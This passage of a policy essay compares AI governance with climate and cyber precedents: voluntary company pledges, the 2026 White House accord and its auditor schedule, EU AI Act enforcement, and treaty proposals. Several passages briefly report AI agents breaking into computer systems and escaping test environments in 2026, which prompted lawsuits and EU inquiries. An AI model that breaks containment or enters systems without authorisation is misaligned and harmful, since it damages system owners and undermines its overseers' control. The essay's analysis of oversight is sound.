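The White House presented the commitments as a first step. The copy of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policies, includes the administration's plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed the order that October, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the voluntary commitments outlasted the stronger measure that was meant to follow them.

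Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 per cent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. But outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company with poor security. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. The commitments also had no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on them.

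The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more precise promises. Sixteen companies, among them the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

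Twelve companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025. This is one of the better results for a voluntary commitment on AI, and the deadline and the public promise probably both helped. Each company still chose its own limits, judged whether it had reached them, and could change them later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. With this clause, OpenAI was unusually frank about facing a prisoner's dilemma, announcing in advance that its restraint might depend on that of others.

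Outsiders have sometimes noticed when a company fell short of a pledge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety information until weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this. The delay drew more scrutiny than most of the missed climate targets, but it's hard to find any sign that Google lost customers over it.

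### The White House accord of September 2026

By 2026 the Trump administration had begun to move back towards oversight. An executive order in June set up the first federal review of the most capable models, though participation was voluntary (Liu, 2026). That summer, companies disclosed break-ins by AI agents, which increased the pressure for more oversight.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to study the auditor's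 reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised it.

At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on the following schedule with the administration's AI task force, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

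| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

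The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2026 Paris Call or the Dumfries House Principles, which have none. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. Finding out whether the audit is any good will be much harder, because the schedule doesn't say when auditors must finish and the published terms don't require companies to release the results. The controls should keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but the standards for those controls are internal.

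Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories then cut their pollution. The White House task force could copy most of this design without a new law if the companies agreed to it.

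Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. Companies that break it might be penalised under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and breaking a public promise about safety could count as deception. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI. Companies could also face private lawsuits. Plaintiffs in a California class action allege that OpenAI violated the state's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident, and that it is no defence that the AI acted autonomously.

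### The arguments over self-regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, broadly supports the accord and thinks it could lead to a standard by which the industry regulates itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves some questions unanswered. Londono warns in the Washington Examiner against rigid rules that could stifle a fast-moving technology before people fully understand its benefits. He expects more powerful models to bring additional risks, and fears that if a government tightens its rules after every advance, they will become ever harsher.

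Some evidence on AI rules supports him. California's computing threshold, for example, may already miss some of the most capable models, less than a year after the law took effect. A company can revise its own standards in a week, and its engineers know its models better than legislators do.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, makes the opposite case in his writing for the Brookings Institution. His main objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) is that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In an earlier article, *The empty national AI policy framework*, he stated the principle that "power does not regulate itself." Google, Amazon and Meta all donate to Brookings, so Wheeler was arguing against the interests of some of its funders.

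Others would keep the voluntary standards but back them with state authority. AI executives offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept if officials and civil society took part and someone could enforce the resulting standards. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

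The climate record supports Wheeler on the central point. Nearly a third of the companies in the 2020 study let a public target disappear, and investors didn't react. Londono's worry about rigid rules is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute. But it doesn't apply to a law that requires each company to hire an independent auditor, publish the findings and tell the truth, because such a law would not need rewriting when a new model appeared.

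### How five developers want to be governed

AI companies now say they want some regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of them. Microsoft's dates from 2023 and the others are more recent.

| Developer | Government power over new models | Outside checks | Wider cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment | Possible treaty with China to slow AI that improves itself |
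| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would become the main testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits | State laws would lead to a national standard |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | Federal authority over national security |
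| Microsoft | A regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence | Advance notice of large training runs |
| Meta | No review before release; the government would see partly trained models instead | No mention of audits | Cooperation between developers and the US government only |

The companies disagree most over whether a government should be able to stop a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that the industry must pace its progress, and Anthropic wants an international body that could coordinate a pause or a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replies that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Google's plan is between the two. It would require a company to certify a significantly more capable model before release, but would give officials no general power to refuse it.

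These positions are roughly what each company's interests would predict. A developer that wants to slow down would lose customers if it did so alone, so it needs a rule that binds its rivals too. A developer that believes it can gain by moving fast has no reason to want such a rule. These interests explain why the companies agree more easily on audits, which burden them all about equally, than on pauses, though they don't make the companies' arguments wrong. The audit proposals also differ. Anthropic's would assign assessors at random, so a company couldn't choose a friendly one, while an audit of the kind Google proposes could at first give a good report to a company that had faithfully followed a weak process.

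OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about who should write the rules in the United States. OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would put the substance of laws from California, New York and Illinois into a federal statute and then stop states from making their own. Anthropic opposes overriding the states unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

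In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Yet the company also offered a full framework of its own. It appeared the day after the June executive order, alongside a bipartisan draft bill from two members of the House of Representatives, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Legislators who borrow from a company's text can still change it, but they have to notice what the company left out. Pielemeier and colleagues find that the companies' proposals fall short of clear rules, and argue that governance should include more people, rest on human rights and assign liability clearly.

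### From climate promises to disclosure law

Laws on climate disclosure usually let companies choose their own targets but require them to publish their emissions and progress. The European Union adopted such a law in 2022, and California adopted one in 2023 for companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, adopted a rule in 2024 that covered emissions targets likely to matter to investors.

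Each of these rules then met resistance. The American commission suspended its rule when opponents sued, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending it in court. The EU delayed its law for many companies that year and then agreed to exempt most of those originally covered. Business groups challenged California's laws in court. Weakening a promise that has become law takes a public vote or a court case, whereas Finnair could drop its 2020 target without either.

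AI safety frameworks have also moved from pledge to law in some American states. Companies promised in Seoul to write these frameworks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish one, to follow it and not to make false statements about it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies with billions in revenue, so the duty to publish may matter more than the fines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says governments and companies are moving towards a consensus on the broad outline of such rules, but warns that disputes over definitions have often been enough to stop legislation.

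A federal law looks less likely. President Trump opposes one, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technology had made earlier proposals obsolete. The accord says only that it may make sense to put its steps into law "over time".

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes further than disclosure. It bans some uses of AI, sets rules for risky ones such as screening job applicants, and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect society as a whole. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

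The law states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups commented on successive drafts but had no vote. The leading developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Raymond and DeNardis require procedures that spread authority among several kinds of actor, and by that standard the process was closer to a wide consultation than to shared rule-making.

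Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code. One that refuses has to prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral were among those that committed to sign, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, objecting most strongly to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign.

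Meta refused to join the code but is still subject to the Act, so its competitors had much less reason to leave. The banks' alliance had no such law behind it. The EU can also change the code faster than the Act, because updating it doesn't require new legislation.

AI developers' duties under EU law began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, published by The Next Web that month, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

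The first reported use of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

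Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these tests, because the Act exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. If they are right, a developer could be fined more than a billion euros over a model it sells, but would risk only damage to its reputation over a more dangerous one that it keeps in the laboratory. The Commission would have to rely on the companies' own promises about models not yet released, unless European legislators narrowed the exemption.

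## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases from cyberspace and climate change differ widely in who decides, what outsiders can check, what a party loses by staying out or cheating, and how fast the rules can change.

| Case | Who decides | What outsiders can check | Cost of staying out or cheating | How fast the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | A board with no government officials; the domain industry can block policies on generic domains | Whether a name leads where it should | Most people cannot reach a site outside the shared root | Years for large changes |
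| Internet Governance Forum | Nobody, because it takes no decisions | Nothing to check | None | It makes no rules |
| UN cyber norms | States, by consensus | Attacks, slowly and often on secret evidence | Occasional sanctions or criminal charges | The eleven norms date from 2015 |
| Paris Call of 2018 | Each signatory for itself | Very little | None | Quick to agree, but nobody has to update it |
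| Response teams and flaw reporting | Engineers and software makers, increasingly with regulators | Whether a flaw is real and a patch works | Fewer warnings from other teams; sometimes legal penalties | Warnings in hours, patches in days or weeks |
| IPCC | Governments and scientists for the summary; scientists for the full report | The published studies behind each finding | Almost none | Six to seven years per cycle |
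| Climate treaties | States, by consensus; under Paris, each sets its own target | National emissions, fairly well | Criticism; countries could avoid Kyoto's penalty by leaving | New targets every five years |
| Montreal Protocol | States, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Gases in the air, raw materials and trade | Lost trade and lost aid | Members first tightened the limits after three years |
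| Company climate pledges | Each company | Mostly what the company publishes | No measurable effect on its share price | Whenever the company likes |

Only ICANN and the Montreal Protocol clearly combine something outsiders can check with serious consequences for leaving, and no major country has left either. The nine cases suggest three patterns, and the exceptions help to explain why each pattern holds. But nine cases are too few to prove a general law, especially since most are well known for going unusually well or badly.

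### Who holds real power

Companies and engineers have the most power where they already run the systems that need governing. Registries can block ICANN policies that would bind them, and Apache's volunteers decided when to release the patch for Log4j. A single government can exclude a company from UN talks on what armies and spies do online. Observers at climate summits can lobby delegates but cannot vote.

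The IPCC fits this pattern least well. Its authors don't control the climate or run the energy industry, yet they control the full report and can keep false sentences out of the summary. Governments accept this because they want the authority of science and cannot produce it themselves. Power seems to go to whoever the others can't do without. A group most often becomes indispensable by running a system, but it can also do so through expertise.

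AI developers run the models and have most of the expertise. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that nobody can design institutions for AI without asking who has power. Private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but they only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

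Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts more emphasis on states, arguing that governments still have the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out agreements, even though AI diplomacy looks multi-stakeholder. These accounts are compatible because Natorski mainly studied non-binding agreements between governments, and states can control the text of those agreements while companies control the models.

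Governments could also take more control of the models, but their interest in doing so comes and goes. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. As Chesterman recounts, the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips.

### Openness and speed

Opening a process to more people often slows it down. ICANN's supporters needed more than 600 meetings and calls to agree on how to replace a largely clerical American role. Trade talks have also slowed as more states joined. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986. The later talks also covered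 many more subjects, so the number of parties was only part of the reason they took longer.

The UN cyber talks fit this pattern least well. Small groups of government experts met without companies or civil society, yet they took eleven years to agree on the 2015 norms. The 2018 Paris Call attracted more than 1,200 supporters, but none of them could block the text. Nearly every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, but members can outvote a government that resists a tighter limit.

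The biggest cause of delay is therefore the number of participants with a veto. AI talks could include companies and campaigners without much delay if these groups could speak but not veto. But an agreement without vetoes may have to require little of its members or offer them something in return. Signatories could agree on the Paris Call quickly because it required little of them, and countries accept majority votes under the Montreal Protocol partly because membership brings them trade and aid.

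### When restraint lasts

Parties tend to keep a burdensome promise when others can see them break it and can penalize them. Neither condition is enough alone. Canada's emissions were public, but it could leave Kyoto before anyone applied the penalty. Illegal CFC-11 producers in China operated under a treaty with a credible trade ban, but for several years nobody knew about them. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that supports the pattern more widely. It found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

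The Paris Agreement is the main exception. It has no penalties for missing a target, yet 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, many of them as clean energy became cheaper. A promise can last without penalties if keeping it becomes cheap enough, but in AI, the falling cost of training makes breaking one cheaper.

### Where AI differs from both fields

AI differs from cyberspace and the climate in how fast it develops, the rivalry around it, the small number of leading developers, the secrecy of their work, and the chance that it will cause serious harm before there is proof of the danger. Each difference makes some precedents less useful and others more useful.

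AI develops quickly, which makes the IPCC's long cycle and the climate treaties' five-yearly targets less suitable models for governing it. Cybersecurity response teams, which can warn one another within hours, and the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits without a new treaty, are more relevant. Chesterman contrasts the quick response to ozone depletion with the slow response to climate change, where scientists largely agree on the problem. Governments have no comparable consensus on the dangers of AI.

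Rivalry weakens the ICANN precedent most. No country gains by leaving the shared root, but *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. The UN cyber talks, where rivals have agreed on norms that neither side can enforce, are therefore a better guide to what US-Chinese diplomacy may produce.

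*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of overlapping institutions describes the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, while strategic AI development takes place in opposing blocs, with NATO on one side and Chinese military programmes on the other. This is a useful warning against expecting commercial standards to restrain armies, but the same model can have both commercial and military uses. In early 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over military use of Claude, which Anthropic's chief executive did not want used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

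*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, is more pessimistic. It argues that most problems of cooperation ease as the damage becomes visible, but that this won't happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. The reward for cheating, it argues, would be so large that countries would face a permanent prisoner's dilemma.

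The essay is right about the size of the reward for cheating, but "permanent" is too strong. Cheap solar panels have helped climate cooperation more than visible damage has, so the climate doesn't fit the usual pattern well either. The reward for cheating would also shrink if governments came to fear their own projects.

The small number of leading developers weakens the comparison with the climate treaties and strengthens the one with the Montreal Protocol, where a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter. Agreement may still be hard to reach, because AI meets two conditions that, according to Cihon and colleagues, make new technologies harder to govern centrally: a few states have much more at stake than others,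 and companies know much more than governments.

The number of developers could also grow. The campaigner's essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that this would make it harder to control which systems people build. Societies would then also have to reduce the harm that dangerous AI could do once it had spread. The teams that defend computer networks are a better model for that task than a treaty among producers.

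Secrecy around AI makes the IPCC, which relies on published research, and the public catalogue of software flaws weaker models for governing it. It also makes company climate pledges a more relevant warning, since outsiders mostly had to rely on companies' own accounts.

Judging by nuclear history, secrecy may hide AI projects from inspectors better than from rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Toby Ord, who describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because competitors close behind would leave them little time for it. Hatz also reviews Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more trust on each side,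 because it risked exposing secrets. AI rivals could therefore find it hardest to share the safety methods they most need.

Serious harm may come before anyone can prove the danger. David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980: acting early is easy, but the risks are still uncertain, and waiting makes them clearer but harder to remedy. This is a reason not to rely on a body like the IPCC alone, and it counts against incident laws that apply only after someone is hurt. It also makes the Montreal Protocol a stronger precedent, because governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

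The negotiators of the ozone treaty had measurements of a hole in the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent for AI is the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, but they can't show how much damage a more capable agent would do. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents and the public to be able to report them too.

Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the UN. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a campaigner, argues that a crisis is not enough, since Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced no change in proportion to the problem. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, it says there must also be a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas. The 2026 break-ins fit this account fairly well. They increased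 pressure for oversight, but the White House accord that followed is voluntary.

### One agency, many bodies or a treaty

People who agree on these differences still disagree about how to govern AI. The main options are a central agency, a regime complex of overlapping bodies, and a binding treaty on the most dangerous models.

Cihon and colleagues weigh a central body against many smaller ones without choosing either. The best argument for centralisation is that one strong institution can set priorities and influence fields beyond its own. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Taking part in one central body also costs less than taking part in a dozen forums, which matters most to poorer countries and campaign groups.

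Fragmentation has also produced bad policy. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs although they warm the climate, and for decades no institution had the authority to resolve the conflict.

The WTO example also shows a danger of centralisation. A trade ban helped make the Montreal Protocol work, but the WTO's power later made negotiators of other treaties reluctant to include similar bans. They may worry less about this now, because the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019. Still, a central AI agency with the wrong priorities could discourage better ideas in the same way. It might also be slow to set up, easier for companies to capture and difficult to reform. Cihon and colleagues warn that a poorly designed agency could be worse than fragmented governance.

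They also argue that an agreement can seldom have both many members and demanding rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement accepted weaker rules to gain American membership, which did not last. The Montreal Protocol avoided this trade-off by starting with a modest limit and tightening it as more countries joined. AI's pace leaves less time to tighten rules gradually.

Politics is a larger obstacle to a central AI agency than design. Roberts and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons helped it gain them. Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body that prepared recommendations for the 2024 UN discussions on AI institutions. He found that governments had no appetite for anything ambitious and no money for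 it.

In their 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue that many bodies would suit AI better than one. Their best argument is that governments can make progress on several fronts at once and choose different members for each task. A scientific body can include everyone, while a security agreement may work only among a few states. They admit that nobody coordinates a regime complex, which can leave gaps and duplicate work. Governments that dislike one forum can also move to another or build their own.

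Roberts and colleagues also favour strengthening existing institutions, and their main precedent is climate governance. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments put less effort into a centralised regime and encouraged cities, regions and companies to act. Roberts and colleagues propose shared goals, better information sharing and, as a stopgap, expert guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They acknowledge that AI involves more rivalry and deeper disagreements about values than climate change does, and that governments and companies have broken climate pledges.

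The climate record supports them less than they suggest. Expected warming has fallen since 2015, but much of that is due to cheap clean energy, and progress has stalled for five years. The climate alliances in finance also show that having many bodies can cause problems. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* argues that the growing number of overlapping initiatives confused investors, and warns advocates of responsible AI investing against repeating this.

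Studies of existing AI bodies raise further doubts. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of more than a hundred AI institutions, which found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. If many bodies do similar work, a regime complex loses much of its main advantage, the division of labour. Chesterman reports a UN estimate that in 2024 only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred belonged to none.

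Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared 15 AI agreements and institutions. Western-led bodies often chose members by shared values and emphasised rights and safety. China's planned organisation would admit any state and emphasise development, though in June 2026 it had almost none of the structures it would need to act. Guey and colleagues see China's plan as an example of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. A choice of forums may benefit countries left out of the Western groups, but it also makes strict rules easier to avoid.

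In 2020 Cihon and colleagues suggested judging the AI regime complex by whether its parts conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. By late 2026 the results were mixed. The United States and China were building separate groups of partners. New York and California had coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and the UN's scientific panel drew on the International AI Safety Report. But no international agreement set binding limits on the models that companies train and use only internally.

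Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty meant to close that gap. Countries would regulate every model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. National testing bodies would examine these models during development, and governments would pause any that the testers found unacceptably risky. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Inspectors could visit data centres, and the rules would ideally cover military projects as well as commercial ones. The best argument for this design is that voluntary promises haven't restrained parties that gain by breaking them, and a treaty could bind rival developers at the same time.

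The Montreal Protocol shows that binding limits can work, but Kyoto shows that they fail if important countries stay out or leave. Scholefield and colleagues therefore consider the participation of the United States and China essential. The history of nuclear arms control suggests why getting both to join will be difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it suspected that the United States would use it to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

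The proposed AI treaty also depends on tests that researchers don't yet know how to make reliable. Britain's testing institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Experts also disagree on where oversight should begin. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a 10,000-fold range. They also describe a dispute over who should bear the burden of proof. Weak tests will let some dangerous models through if officials have to prove danger, but could stop almost every advanced model if developers have to prove safety.

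A regime complex can include a binding treaty, as the climate regime complex includes the Montreal Protocol, so choosing one doesn't entirely rule out the other. The overlapping bodies in a regime complex can assess evidence, write standards and help poorer countries without waiting for a treaty. But in the nine cases, no loose set of institutions stopped a powerful state from doing something it saw as important to its interests. A treaty might also fail to do so, but it could at least set a common limit and give inspectors the right to check compliance.

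### How far to trust the comparisons

All these arguments are open to the objection that people may choose precedents that suit conclusions they already hold. Climate policy alone has been used to support three different conclusions, so it can't settle which one is right. Roberts and colleagues use it to argue for decentralised action, while *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, another article by Chesterman, published in Just Security, uses it as the prime example of failing global institutions. *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay by Schwab that the forum LessWrong rejected, uses climate and ozone policy to argue for strict AI rules before the dangers are certain.

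Critics also object that AI is too different from earlier problems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) accepts that borrowing from existing frameworks is a normal way for institutions to learn, and often works. But it argues that AI strains these frameworks, and that policymakers fall into an "analogy trap" because they misunderstand what AI has become. It proposes treating AI systems as actors in society instead of tools, which is also an analogy, to the people and organisations the law already recognises.

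Hatz defends analogies after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Even an incomplete model can provide concepts for describing a rivalry, help people avoid designs that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences between the fields may also be instructive. For example, inspectors can count nuclear material but would have much more trouble checking software.

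The warnings are the most valuable of these uses, because people can compare them with what happened. A precedent that only makes bold ideas respectable is much weaker evidence. The Baruch Plan shows that governments once considered international control of a technology, but it doesn't show that they would accept it for AI. Hatz also notes that researchers can't rerun history with a different policy and often have only one example to learn from. The most relevant comparison may also change faster than they can publish.

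It is safer to borrow for one task at a time. Klein and Patrick separate scientific assessment, common standards, benefit sharing and collective security, then look for precedents for each. The IPCC can then be a good model for involving governments in science even though it is a poor one for publishing quickly. This limits the damage from a bad comparison, but somebody still has to check whether the borrowed part works without the rest.

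The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used on frontier AI, along with random audits and escalating penalties, so that obeying the rules costs less than evading them. If permits for a large training run cost $50 million and auditors caught one evader in five, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million. This could work for AI if auditors can find hidden training runs. But unlike carbon permits, computing permits would need constant revision, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year.

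Some climate writers explain what went wrong better than they design remedies. Schwab identifies shared problems, such as free-riding and political inertia, but most of the essay's remedies, including licences before release and international coordination, were already familiar in AI policy. *Notes from the other existential risk* offers lessons mainly for campaigners. It argues that the climate movement was wrong to dismiss adaptation as surrender for so long and relied too much on facts and fear. It advises AI safety advocates to start from people's everyday concerns. In an Anthropic survey it cites, 64 per cent of respondents worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27 per cent about AI going rogue.

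This might help build public support for regulation, but governments would still have to decide what to regulate. Public concern about jobs could also produce laws that protect workers but don't restrict dangerous models. The essay's advice on China has similar limits. Climate campaigners long treated China as an obstacle, but it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, and the essay warns against writing the country off on AI. China's climate policy changed partly because its companies could profit from clean energy. Nobody has yet found a comparable way for Chinese or American companies to profit from limiting their most capable models.
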